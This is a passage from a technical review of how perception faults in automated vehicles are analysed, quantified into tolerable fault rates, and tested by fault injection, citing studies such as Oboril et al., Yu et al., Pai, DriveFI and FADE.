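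In the fourth step, analysts ask why a controller might act in this way. The system may have missed an object, or the planner may have the right object list but rely on the driver to brake. The cause may also be a deliberate delay, such as the one second that Uber had programmed into its Tempe car. An analyst who asked when a braking command could come too late would have had good reason to examine that delay, which a tree of failed components would leave out.

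Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, make the same distinction between reliability and safety. They associate FMEA with failures that are not dangerous, fault trees with failures that are, and STPA with both dangerous failures and dangers that involve no failure.

Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, say that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found, and more, at much lower cost. Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *UniSTPA*, also favour STPA, but they rate its cost and time as high and those of fault trees and FMEA as low.

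STPA does not estimate how likely a hazard is. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) therefore links unsafe control actions to a hazard analysis and risk assessment, which supplies risk measures.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Needs | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | A list of parts or functions | The effects of single faults | Most combinations, and hazards without a fault |
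| Fault tree | A named hazard and the system's structure | Combinations of events that cause the hazard | The size and duration of errors |
| MoSAFE | Models of the scenario, planner and tracker | How large or long an error must be to cause harm | Scenarios nobody has modelled, and causes inside a neural network |
| Fault tree with Bayesian network | Probabilities for every state and dependency | Shared causes, and likely causes of an observed failure | The duration of errors, unless the network includes time |
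| STPA | A model of who controls what | Unsafe commands, even from components that meet their specifications | Limits on errors, and probabilities |

A developer can use several of these methods in sequence. For example, STPA might identify releasing the brakes too soon as a danger, MoSAFE can then calculate how many missed frames would cause it, and a Bayesian network can show whether fog would cause those misses in both sensors.

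### End-to-end driving systems

All these methods are harder to apply when one trained model replaces the chain from detector to planner. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), research has increasingly moved towards models that turn raw sensor data directly into control commands or a planned path. If a model has no object list, a fault such as "the vehicle is missing from the list" is meaningless. Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept that their backward reasoning does not work for systems made up mainly of neural networks. These networks pass embeddings to each other, and decoding the embeddings recovers only part of the information.

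Kou and colleagues adapted STPA to end-to-end driving. Conventional STPA treats the whole model as a single controller and examines it in operation. Their method, UniSTPA, also covers the model's development, in five stages: gathering information, preparing data, training, verification and deployment. It counts engineers' decisions as control actions too, so leaving the weaving traffic at slip roads out of the training scenes is an unsafe action for a system that drives on motorways. Nine of the paper's 14 representative unsafe actions arise before verification.

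For each action, the analysts look for causes and derive requirements. One action is training a perception module that does not reliably detect small obstacles such as debris. The possible causes are too few examples, poor labels and a network design that is bad at detecting small moving targets. The corresponding requirements are a dedicated dataset with labelling standards and a better network design.

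This checklist is useful, but it does not solve the problem of the missing object list. Kou and colleagues analyse "modular" end-to-end systems, which are trained as a whole but keep separate perception and planning modules with explicit interfaces. They do not analyse single-network systems. The action about small obstacles is really a perception fault, and analysts could identify it only because there was a perception module to examine. The paper gives no failure rates and leaves quantitative methods to future work.

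A different approach is to experiment on the model itself. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, studied Alpamayo-1.5, a model that receives camera images and the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning and generates a path for the next 6.4 s. They distinguish three reasons why it might not brake for an obstacle:

- Its internal representation contains no information about the obstacle.
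- The part that generates the path cannot produce a suitable stop.
- The information is there and a stop is possible, but the information has too little influence on the path.

To test the first, they created pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether an obstacle stood in the lane. A simple classifier that read the model's internal visual representation could tell them apart almost perfectly, with a score of 0.998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet in every scene with the obstacle 8 to 12 m away, the planned path ran into it. (In some of the 8 m scenes there was no room left to stop.)

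They then let the model drive in 24 simulated scenes in which a car ahead stopped and only braking could prevent a collision. The model slowed by about 2 m/s but hit the stopped car in 13 scenes. To test the second explanation, the researchers supplied the obstacle's exact position and, as the model generated each path, nudged the path towards stopping short of the obstacle. This eliminated the collisions without any retraining, so the model was able to produce a safe stop.

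That leaves the third explanation, and another experiment supports it. Removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the planned forward movement about ten times as much as blanking out the cameras did. The model was largely planning to keep the car at its current speed.

In the small fault tree, this failure would come under *P*, the planner's failure to request braking, because there is no missed detection. In STPA, it would be a braking command that comes too late or not at all. Neither method could have identified the cause without the experiments.

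The evidence that the model perceived the hazard is weaker for the 13 collisions than for the paired scenes. The near-perfect score is for telling an obstacle from an empty road, but the 24 driving scenes always had a car ahead, and the model needed to recognize whether it had stopped. Cercola and colleagues report that, in the simulator they used for those scenes, their classifiers were worse at telling stopped cars from moving ones than at telling cars from empty road. Some of the 13 collisions may therefore have begun with a perception error in which the model detected the car but not that it was stationary. Researchers could check this by testing whether the model's internal representation separates stopped from moving cars in the same 24 scenes.

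## Setting tolerable fault rates

Fault trees and MoSAFE show how a perception fault can lead to a crash, but not how often developers may let the fault occur. To set that limit, developers start from an acceptable accident rate and work backwards through this relation:

accident rate = fault rate × P(the situation makes the fault matter) × P(nothing else prevents harm)

Suppose a developer accepts one crash in a million hours caused by undetected vehicles ahead. The car has to brake for a vehicle ahead during 2% of its driving time, and in half of these cases a swerve would still avoid a crash. The tolerable fault rate is then

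10⁻⁶ / (0.02 × 0.5) = 10⁻⁴ per hour

This is one fault in 10,000 hours or, at ten frames a second, one in 360 million frames.

For a rare situation, it is easier to set the tolerable fault rate as a probability per occurrence of the situation. If the example car encounters a stationary vehicle once in ten hours, the same target allows it to report the vehicle too late in 10⁻⁶ / (0.1 × 0.5) = 2 × 10⁻⁵ of approaches, or one in 50,000. A detector that misses nine frames in a row in 0.8% of approaches, like the one with correlated misses described earlier, would fail at 400 times this rate.

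### Human drivers as the benchmark

Most targets come from accident statistics. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, count 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries on German motorways in 2019, over 252.8 billion kilometres of driving. At an average speed of 100 km/h, this is about one such accident per 130,000 hours of driving. They suggest that automated cars should be 10 to 100 times better than human drivers.

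*Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang et al., 2025) cites a rate about 50 times lower for German motorways, 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one accident in 6.7 million hours. This rate is probably lower because it covers only fatal accidents. A target therefore has to specify which accidents it counts. Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest a separate limit on the crash rate for each severity class.

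ISO 21448 gives little help with setting tolerable fault rates. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes that the standard promotes quantitative acceptance criteria but contains few binding requirements compared with ISO 26262 or UL 4600.

### The failure-rate model

Oboril and colleagues, from Intel and Mobileye, link perception errors to the mean time between failures (MTBF), where a failure is a collision. They sort errors by their effect on the planner:

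- A *Type I* error makes a situation seem more dangerous than it is. Examples are a ghost and a vehicle reported too close.
- A *Type II* error makes it seem less dangerous. Examples are a missed vehicle and one reported too far away or too fast.

An error of either type is *safety-relevant* only if it changes the planner's decision about whether to make an emergency manoeuvre. For a car following another, a Type II error is safety-relevant if the reported distance is above the required safe distance while the true distance is below it. A safety-relevant error is *severe* if it can cause a collision in injury class S2 or S3, which the researchers equate with a speed difference of more than 30 km/h at impact.

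The collision rate *λ* is the sum over both types:

*λ* = *λ*₁ × *p*₁ + *λ*₂ × *p*₂, and MTBF = 1 / *λ*

Here *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are the rates of the two error types, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of being in a situation where an error of that type causes a collision. The model treats errors and situations as independent. It has no third factor for other ways of preventing harm, because it counts every error in such a situation as a collision.

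The situations come from HighD, 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorway traffic. The analysis excludes Type I errors because a false alarm would produce a severe collision only if it caused emergency braking for a full second with another car less than 20 m behind at 130 km/h. For Type II errors, a situation is dangerous if the vehicle ahead is braking, or if the car is catching up and could reach it within 5 s. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

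| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in dangerous situations | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% | 7.2% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% | 11.3% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% | 1.4% |

The products add up to 19.9%, so about one severe miss in five would cause a collision. Oboril and colleagues conclude that severe misses must be rarer than 10⁻⁴ per hour, or one in 10,000 hours, to match human drivers. That figure is rounded, and their numbers give a stricter limit of one in 130,000 × 0.199 ≈ 26,000 hours. An MTBF of ten million hours would require fewer than one severe miss in two million hours.

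This calculation assumes that misses are equally frequent at every speed. The researchers argue that a sensor's physics does not depend on speed, and that a car should never drive so fast that its safe distance exceeds its sensor range. But detectors usually get worse with distance well before the end of that range, and a faster car has to detect vehicles farther away. In these data, the effect on the limit is moderate, since making misses ten times as frequent above 130 km/h would lower the permitted rate at lower speeds by about 40%.

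The researchers also ran the model in the other direction, starting from a test of the lidar detector PointPillars on 1.4 hours of recordings from the Lyft dataset. The detector had three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. The researchers counted each frame as a separate error, or 12.1 errors an hour, for which the model gives an MTBF of 0.4 hours. Counting each miss as one error would raise the MTBF to 2.3 hours.

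Both results are far below the human level, but the test was deliberately pessimistic. It used an academic detector with one sensor, and assumed that every missed vehicle was stationary and that the car was driving at the speed limit. The requirement of "one error in 26,000 hours" also does not specify whether to count frames or misses, and the choice affects how strict it is. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that one miss of 500 frames and 100 misses of five frames each give the same rate in their model, and plan to include duration.

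### Separate limits for size and frequency

Yu and colleagues add one factor to the basic product. For each kind of perception error, they multiply the probabilities that the error occurs, that the scenario makes it dangerous, that nobody can control the result, and that harm of a given severity follows. They add up these products to get an upper limit on the probability of that harm, which holds even if several errors can occur together. They assume that planning and braking contribute almost nothing to the risk.

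Position and speed errors have a maximum tolerable size. The *collision severity model* calculates how fast a car would hit the vehicle ahead if perception overestimated the distance, and finds the largest error that keeps the speed difference at impact within 50 km/h. In the main case, a car at 130 km/h follows another at 80 km/h, and the safe-distance formulas of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety require a gap of 109.4 m. The vehicle ahead then brakes at 6 m/s², and the car behind brakes equally hard after a reaction time of 0.75 s. The simulation gives a maximum distance error of 17 m and a maximum speed error of 10 km/h.

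These limits are too generous for a safety requirement. Yu and colleagues remove position and speed errors from the risk calculation once perception meets the limits, although a position error of 17 m still causes a collision at about 50 km/h. Under Oboril and colleagues' 30 km/h threshold for severe injuries, the permitted error would be less than 6 m. When both errors occur together, with perception overestimating the distance by 17 m and the other vehicle's speed by 10 km/h, the same braking formulas give an impact at 66 km/h.

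Missed vehicles receive a limit on frequency, which depends on distance. In this *Bayesian model*, *pᵢ* is the rate of misses in distance band *i*, and *Eᵢ* is the probability that a miss there leads to a collision, estimated from HighD. The rates must satisfy

*p*₁*E*₁ + *p*₂*E*₂ + … + *p*₈*E*₈ ≤ 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

The target on the right comes from US accident statistics. Many combinations of rates satisfy this condition, so the researchers choose the one that minimises the total amount of testing. As a result, the limits are strictest where misses are most dangerous, but not in direct proportion. If a miss in one band is four times as likely to cause a collision as in another, the ideal limit is half as high. For misses that last 1 s, they obtain:

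| Distance to the vehicle | Maximum rate per hour | One miss in |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25 m | 5.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 197,000 hours |
| 25–50 m | 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ | 170,000 hours |
| 50–75 m | 2.63 × 10⁻⁵ | 38,000 hours |
| 75–100 m | 8.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 12,000 hours |
| 100–125 m | 2.07 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,800 hours |
| 175–200 m | 1.56 × 10⁻³ | 640 hours |

A single limit for all distances would demand too much of distant detections or too little of near ones.

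Yu and colleagues then divide the requirement for the 25–50 m band among the inputs to EagerMOT, a tracker that combines camera and lidar detections. They perturb the inputs and estimate how much each one affects the tracker's misses using Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The accuracy of the lidar boxes and the lidar's missed detections affected the tracker's misses far more than any camera input did.

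The final check does not show that the tracker meets the requirement. It compares a measured miss rate of 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ per frame with a limit of 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. At ten frames a second, the measured rate is about five missed frames an hour, or about 850,000 times the limit. The test recordings had 5,793 frames, which is less than ten minutes of driving and far too little to verify a limit of one miss in 170,000 hours.

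### A risk budget in a safety case

Salay and colleagues place this kind of calculation inside a safety case. Their template starts with a claim that misperceptions cause crashes with at most a certain probability. This probability serves as a budget, which developers divide among hazardous misperception patterns, with a remainder for patterns that nobody has identified. For each pattern, they multiply three upper limits:

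crash probability ≤ P(crash, given the pattern) × P(pattern, given the scenario) × P(scenario)

In the "stopped car ahead" case, the pattern is 14 or more missed frames. Salay and colleagues cautiously assume that this pattern always causes a crash, so the first factor is 1. The second factor is the rate described earlier, about one approach in 10,000. For the third factor, they assume that intersections are 500 m apart and that a stopped car stands at each one. The car travels 1.11 m per frame at 40 km/h, so one frame in 450 ends such a scenario, a probability of 0.0022. The product of the three factors is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.

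This number looks small because it applies to a single frame. There are 36,000 frames in an hour, so the limit allows 0.008 crashes an hour, or one in about 126 hours. The detector may be much safer than that, since the calculation is conservative at several points. If more data lowered the limit for crowded scenes to the limit for uncrowded ones, the overall limit would improve to one crash in about 1,080 hours without any change to the detector.

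The remainder, the allowance for unidentified patterns, is harder to support with evidence. Salay and colleagues suggest using NHTSA's typology of pre-crash scenarios, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and basing the allowance on the other 0.6%. This assumes that automated cars crash in the same kinds of situation as human drivers, which may not be true of a car that brakes for objects that aren't there or fails to recognise an overturned lorry.

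The template is convenient for developers who retrain their networks often, because a new detector changes only the measured miss rates at the bottom of the argument. Developers can then recalculate the limits higher up automatically.

### Runway signs

Aviation has a procedure for dividing an acceptable failure probability among the parts of an aircraft, but engineers normally apply it only to hardware and rely on rigorous development for software. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) applies the procedure to a neural network in an aircraft emergency-braking system. The network detects No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis, so that the system can warn the pilots. Pai argues that a trained network can have a failure probability even though it always gives the same answer to the same image, because the images it receives vary at random.

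The pilots are the main safeguard, so the loss of a warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Halving this to account for the number of signs and the length of an average flight leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

The system looks at 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. A failure therefore requires at least seven misses. If each image has the same miss probability *p* and the misses are independent, the condition is

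P(failure) = Σ C(12, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵏ < 2 × 10⁻⁴, summed from *k* = 7 to 12

The largest *p* that satisfies it is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which would give a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses a sign in one image in ten would therefore be good enough for a system that may fail only once in 5,000 taxi operations.

The result assumes that successive images are independent, and Pai acknowledges that images from a moving aircraft are not. Pai defends the calculation as a way to specify requirements, not to verify them, and argues that random misses lie between the best and worst possible behaviour. The limit of 0.1 can still be unsafe, because a network that always misses the same 10% of signs meets it but fails 500 times as often as permitted. Pai does require engineers to test the complete sign detector on realistic, dependent images, which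 could expose such a network.

The requirements cover only taxiing scenes that contain a sign. Pai leaves false detections for future work and notes that omitting them makes the present requirements too optimistic.

### Recovery after late detection

Perception often detects a hazard late instead of missing it altogether, and the car may still have time to respond. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models this as a random process. The modeled car moves between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection, whether it is driving faster than 15 m/s and whether a hazard requires it to brake. The paper uses recordings of human drivers to estimate how often cars change state.

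When a hazard appears, perception detects it at once or overlooks it for a short time. The driving policy, which includes the planner and its safety monitors, can also fail to respond correctly. The researchers calculated the probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours, about a year of uninterrupted driving:

| Assumed weakness | Probability of a serious accident |
|---|---|
| Perception overlooks one hazard in 1,000 | 0.1% |
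| Perception overlooks one hazard in 10,000 | about 0.01% |
| The driving policy fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour while a hazard is present | 1.2% |

In further experiments, raising the driving policy's failure rate after a late detection from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ made almost no difference, because late detections were so rare. If perception detects one hazard in 10,000 late and the policy then fails at a rate of 10⁻³, late detections contribute only about 1% as much risk as ordinary policy failures at 10⁻⁵. The contributions would be equal if perception detected one hazard in 100 late.

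Popov and colleagues consider their assumed perception rates very optimistic, so a developer with a weaker detector may gain more from better recovery than these results suggest. In the recovery experiments, Popov and colleagues also assumed that no accident happens before perception finds the hazard. In fast driving away from intersections, the model's average delay is 0.8 s. If delays are exponentially distributed with this average, roughly a third would last nine or more frames, by which point the car in the running example could no longer stop in time.

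The model is more useful for comparing weaknesses than for predicting an accident rate, because several of its main inputs are assumptions. For example, the same perception failure rate caused more serious accidents in fast driving between intersections than through them. Popov and colleagues would therefore improve perception between intersections first.

### How much test data a rate demands

A test without a single failure does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true failure probability per trial is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with confidence *C* that the probability is below *p*, developers need

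*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

failure-free trials. For 95% confidence and a small *p*, this is about 3 / *p*. The same rule applies to hours of driving:

| Requirement | Limit | Failure-free test for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Severe crashes at the human level on German motorways | One in 130,000 hours | 390,000 hours |
| Severe misses, from the model by Oboril and colleagues | One in 26,000 hours | 78,000 hours |
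| Misses within 25 m, from Yu and colleagues | One in 197,000 hours | 590,000 hours |
| Missed signs, from Pai | One in 5,000 taxi operations | 15,000 taxi operations |

One failure during the test raises the required amount from 3 / *p* to about 4.7 / *p*.

Measuring severe misses instead of crashes shortens the test only by a factor of five, because one severe miss in five would cause a collision. More usefully, developers can look for misses in recordings, without endangering anyone, and run each new version of the detector on the same data. But someone has to label where the real objects were. At ten frames a second, 78,000 hours of recordings contain 2.8 billion frames, and even a tiny share of wrong labels would produce more apparent misses than the requirement allows.

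Pai's requirement for single images needs much less data. To estimate the miss rate to within 0.012, with at most a 0.1% chance of a larger deviation, Pai calculates a minimum of

ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393 independent images

If engineers took these images from sequences of 12, they would have about 2,200 separate approaches to a sign, far fewer than the 15,000 needed to verify the requirement on the whole detector. The images would also not be independent.

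### Dependence between faults

Redundancy seems to reduce the testing needed to verify a low fault rate. Suppose a car is allowed to miss a stationary vehicle in at most one approach in a million. Testing this directly takes three million approaches. If the car has two independent sensors, each is allowed to miss one vehicle in 1,000, and testing each sensor takes only 3,000 approaches.

The saving disappears quickly if the sensors tend to miss the same vehicles. With a miss probability *p* for each sensor and a correlation *ρ* between their misses, the probability that both miss is

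*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If two channels each miss with probability *p* = 0.001, a correlation of 0.01 between their misses raises the joint miss rate from one in a million to 11 in a million, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 100 in a million. To show that the correlation is low enough, developers have to look for joint misses, which takes about as much data as measuring the joint miss rate directly.

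*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated* (2021) found in experiments that neural networks performing the same task made errors on the same inputs, at least in some cases, even when their training data, architecture and training were kept separate. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, to imitate different sensors, reduced the correlation between their errors more effectively, but still did not allow the full saving in test data that independent systems would.

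Faults can also depend on the traffic situation, contrary to the assumption in the failure-rate model. Suppose half of all severe misses occur in heavy rain, and dangerous situations are twice as common in rain as in dry weather. Collisions would then be about 50% more frequent than the model predicts from the averages. Developers can correct the estimate by calculating the risk separately for rain and dry weather and adding the results. The model of Oboril and colleagues and the safety-case template both allow conditions to be separated this way, but developers then need enough test data for each condition.

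Carmakers are unlikely to have full statistical proof before they release a system. Popov and colleagues say that carmakers commonly start with a small fleet and expand it if no surprises occur. Once the fleet has driven far enough to establish its accident rate directly, that estimate will be more precise than one from a detailed model using the same data. They think such models are mainly useful earlier, when designers divide the permitted failures between perception and planning, or want to estimate how safe a car would be in a country where it has not yet driven.

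## Testing fault models by injection

A small test fleet will rarely encounter faults that are supposed to occur at most once in 100,000 hours. Engineers can instead cause such faults on purpose, usually in simulation, and observe how the vehicle responds. They can then check that faults graded as severe in the fault model lead to hazards and that errors within its tolerances do not.

In the running example, a tester could delete the stationary vehicle from the object list for eight frames, starting at 60 m, and then for nine. If the car crashes after eight missing frames, the limit is unsafe. If it still stops after fifteen, the limit is safe but stricter than necessary. Safe runs cannot fully confirm a tolerance, though a single crash refutes it.

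Testers can inject faults at three places, which answer different questions:

| Place | Example | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Fog in the lidar points | Whether the rest of the system compensates for a physical cause | The effect of causes that nobody has simulated |
| The network and its hardware | A flipped bit in a weight | Which chip faults the software and the controller absorb | Mistakes of an intact network, such as missing an overturned lorry |
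| The object list | A deleted vehicle | How large or long an error the planner tolerates | What causes the error and how often it occurs |

Injecting faults into the object list tests a graded fault model most directly, because the model's limits are stated in the same quantities as the list. But the injected fault can be milder than a real one. Autoware's planner receives a cloud of obstacle points along with the object list, so deleting a vehicle only from the list leaves its points in the cloud, whereas a real failure of all sensors would remove those too.

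### DriveFI's search for critical faults

Early tools mostly injected faults at random. One of them, AVFI, combined the CARLA simulator with a learned driving agent and measured the traffic violations caused by faults in sensors, communication paths, actuators and software. *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems* (Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes AVFI as its forerunner.

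Random faults seldom cause harm. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) spent several weeks injecting 5,000 random faults into driving systems from Nvidia and Baidu and found no safety hazards. Only 1.93% of the single-bit faults led to wrong actuator commands, and the systems recovered each time. The researchers say this is because the software recalculates its state 60 to 100 times a second, filters smooth out sudden changes, and most traffic scenes leave room for a mistake.

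Their tool, DriveFI, therefore looks for the moments when there is no such room. It calculates a *safety potential*, the distance the car can travel without hitting anything minus the distance it needs to stop. The search has four steps:

1. Simulate drives with and without random faults, and train a Bayesian network on them. The network learns how the software's variables affect the car's motion at the next time step.
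2. Record a fault-free drive.
3. For each recorded frame and each candidate fault, set the affected variable to its faulty value in the network, predict the car's motion and recalculate the safety potential.
4. Keep the faults that turn a positive safety potential into zero or less, and run only these in the simulator.

If a fault makes the example car speed up from 20 to 21 m/s, its braking distance at 6 m/s² grows by 3.4 m, so the fault is critical only while the safety potential is below 3.4 m. In one of the paper's cases, another car changes lanes and cuts the potential from 20 m to 2 m. A jump in the throttle command at that moment causes a crash.

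Jha and colleagues started with 98,400 candidate faults, which would have taken 615 days to simulate. Their tool, DriveFI, selected 561 of them in under four hours, and 460 of these (82%) caused hazards in the simulator. All 460 occurred in 68 of 7,200 scenes.

The comparison with random injection somewhat overstates the search's advantage. If 460 of the 98,400 candidates are hazardous, 5,000 random draws from the same list should hit about 23 of them. The random trials found none, so they probably covered a milder mix of faults, including bit flips in the graphics processor. The 82% is the share of selected faults that were hazardous, so it doesn't show how many hazardous faults the search missed.

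### Damaged camera and lidar data

In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) applied a search to sensor faults. Their tool, FADE, contains 16 camera fault models and 8 lidar fault models. They tested it on Baidu's driving system Apollo, which combines both sensors, with 100 simulated traffic scenarios for each fault.

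FADE runs each scenario with and without the fault and counts a violation only if the fault-free car commits none. Otherwise, testers might blame the fault for a mistake that Apollo makes anyway. A genetic algorithm then varies the fault's settings, such as the length and angle of rain streaks. It favours settings that bring the car closer to a collision or farther from its fault-free path. The table gives some of the results, averaged over ten repetitions:

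| Sensor | Fault | Violations in 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Mist on the lens | 0.2 |
| Camera | Tilted mounting | 0.6 |
| Camera | Raindrops on the lens | 10.2 |
| Camera | Overexposure | 28.1 |
| Camera | Broken lens | 34.2 |
| Lidar | Noise from a faulty circuit | 51.0 |
| Lidar | Lost laser beams | 60.8 |
| Lidar | Tilted mounting | 95.0 |

Apollo takes objects' positions mainly from the lidar, so it hardly reacts to a tilted camera. A tilted lidar makes it misplace the objects around the car, and the camera cannot correct this. Having both sensors therefore protected Apollo much better against camera faults than against lidar faults.

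The ranking also differs from one based on detector scores. In Ceccarelli and Secci's tests, raindrops harmed a camera detector more than a cracked lens did, but in Apollo the broken lens caused over three times as many violations as raindrops did. The studies used different detectors and images, so this only weakly suggests that detector scores are a poor substitute for testing the whole system.

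These counts do not measure severity, because collisions, blocking another road user, speeding, running a red light and failing to arrive all count as violations. For example, a shift in the camera's colour balance made Apollo mistake a green light for a red one and hold up traffic. The counts are not frequencies either, because the algorithm looks for the worst settings in a permitted range. A count of 95 for a tilted lidar means that the range includes harmful angles, but the tilt from a typical knock may be harmless.

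Testers have to increase the damage step by step to find a tolerance. Expósito Jiménez, Macher and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems*, do this to validate systems under ISO 21448. They inject "performance insufficiencies", such as a shorter field of view or lower accuracy, regardless of what causes them. They shorten a lidar's field of view by removing all points beyond a set distance. To simulate a specific triggering condition such as snow, testers must damage the data from all sensors at once, because snow affects them all.

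| Visibility | Collision rate | Assumed probability of such visibility | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 60 m | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 45 m | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 30 m | 0.66 | 0.050 | 0.00040 |
| 20 m | 1 | 0.018 | 0.00070 |
| 15 m | 1 | 0.0067 | 0.00026 |

The vehicle drove at up to 22.2 m/s. At that speed, the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula requires a distance of 81 m to a stationary obstacle, using the paper's values for response time, acceleration and braking. A fault model based on this formula would class 60 m visibility as a fault, yet the vehicle avoided a collision even at 45 m. The formula is conservative because it assumes that the vehicle accelerates during the response time and then brakes only gently. The example car needs 43.3 m to stop, so its limit falls in the same interval as the tested vehicle's.

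The risk score is the collision rate multiplied by a severity factor and the probability in the third column. This probability falls by a factor of 2.7 at every level, so it follows an assumed exponential curve instead of weather records. With real frequencies, the highest risk might be at 15 m or 30 m instead of 20 m.

A second series added noise to the lidar points. Noise levels of 0.75% to 2.99% led to hazardous behaviour but no collisions, while 5.97% led to a collision every time. A tester who counted only collisions would have set the tolerance several times too high.

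### Bit flips in a lane-detection network

Radiation or ageing can change a bit in a chip's memory. Hegde and colleagues developed a method called TIARA to estimate what such faults do to a vehicle's motion. They tested it on YOLOP, a network that finds lane markings in camera images, paired with a controller that steers the car towards the centre of the lane. The nine scenarios covered a straight road, a bend, and a straight road where another car changes lanes, each in daylight, at night and in rain.

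TIARA first flips the most significant bit of each of the network's 7.94 million weights, one at a time, and measures how far the estimated lane centre moves in three still images per scenario. It then simulates 23 s of driving with each of the 1,000 worst faults. The two steps took about 6,650 hours of computing time for all scenarios, compared with an estimated 264,000 hours to simulate a drive with each fault.

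No fault in layers 15 to 33 moved the lane centre. Some of these layers serve object detection and other tasks instead, so a bit flip that is harmless for lane keeping could still make the car miss an obstacle.

The controller compensated for most of the remaining faults. In the night scenario with another car, 70% of the 1,000 worst faults raised the peak steering angle to more than 1.5 times its normal value. But the car left its lane only twice in the daylight tests, three times at night and nine times in rain.

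From these counts, Hegde and colleagues conclude that 0.2% to 0.9% of faults are critical. These percentages are shares of the worst faults, not all possible faults. They also correspond to two and nine departures in 1,000 runs, but each weather condition had 3,000 runs. If the counts are totals for each condition, the range should be 0.07% to 0.3%.

The study simulated daylight drives to test whether the faults it graded as high-impact were severe and those it graded as low-impact were not. It used 200 faults from each group and 200 that had no effect on the still images. On the straight road, sideways acceleration peaked at 5.7 m/s² with the high-impact faults and at about 0.13 m/s² with the other two groups. This supports the grading, although a sample of 200 could contain no severe faults even if up to about 1.5% of low-impact faults were severe.

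Most of the driving tests took place at 12 km/h, which gives the controller plenty of time to correct an error. The researchers expect more failures at higher speeds. In a separate test of emergency lane keeping at 60 km/h, two high-impact faults made the car leave its lane, but none of the low-impact faults did.

### Hallucinations in the object list

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) change what perception reports to the controller without simulating the causes of perception errors. They call any such distortion a hallucination. In their simulation, an automated car has to cross a one-way street through a gap between five cars that have right of way. They compared 8,695 runs without injection to 9,661 runs with it enabled.

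| Injected error | Odds of a collision relative to runs without injection |
|---|---|
| A missed car | 5.2 |
| A blind region | 4.9 |
| All positions rotated | 2.5 |
| A ghost car | 2.2 |
| Delayed information | 1.8 |
| All distances wrong by the same factor | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

Size and direction mattered as much as the type of error. A delay of 0.29 s had no significant effect, but 0.58 s tripled the odds of a collision. Rotating the positions by 25° to the right raised the odds sevenfold, while rotating them to the left had no significant effect. A fault model with a single grade for "rotated positions" would not capture this difference.

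The result for wrong distances may hide a similar difference. The simulation multiplied all distances by a random factor between 0 and 2, so it mixed overestimates with underestimates. Errors in one direction could be dangerous even though the average effect was small.

### Brief and lasting errors

A common objection to injection is that independent random errors understate the danger of persistent ones. Nascimento and colleagues injected both kinds. Their program determined at random every 14.5 ms whether to inject an *intermittent* error, but determined only once, at the start of the run, whether to inject a *permanent* one. Intermittent errors raised the odds of a collision by a factor of 2.3 and permanent errors by a factor of 3.9.

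The real difference is much larger, because most "permanent" runs contained no error. The researchers set the probability of injection to 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%, which averages 18%. By the published odds, about 1.3% of runs without injection and 4.8% of "permanent" runs ended in a collision. If the "permanent" runs without an error had the same 1.3% collision rate, about 20% of those with an error ended in a collision. Intermittent errors must have occurred in nearly every run of that kind, but only about 3% of those runs ended in a collision, because independent draws rarely produce long gaps.

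The same arithmetic casts doubt on another of the study's results. The average minimum distance to the nearest car was 8.62 m without injection and 1.73 m less in the "permanent" runs. If only 18% of those runs contained an error, the distance in that 18% would have had to shrink by 9.5 m on average, which is more than the full 8.62 m. Something else must have differed between the two groups. The collision results are more credible, since the odds of a collision did not rise significantly at probabilities of 1% and 5% but were 8.5 times as high at 50%. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how often errors were active.

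Testers can avoid the problem by injecting gaps of a fixed length, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima did. They can also learn the timing of errors from recordings. Nascimento and colleagues cite hidden Markov models and generative networks that reproduce how errors persist over time.

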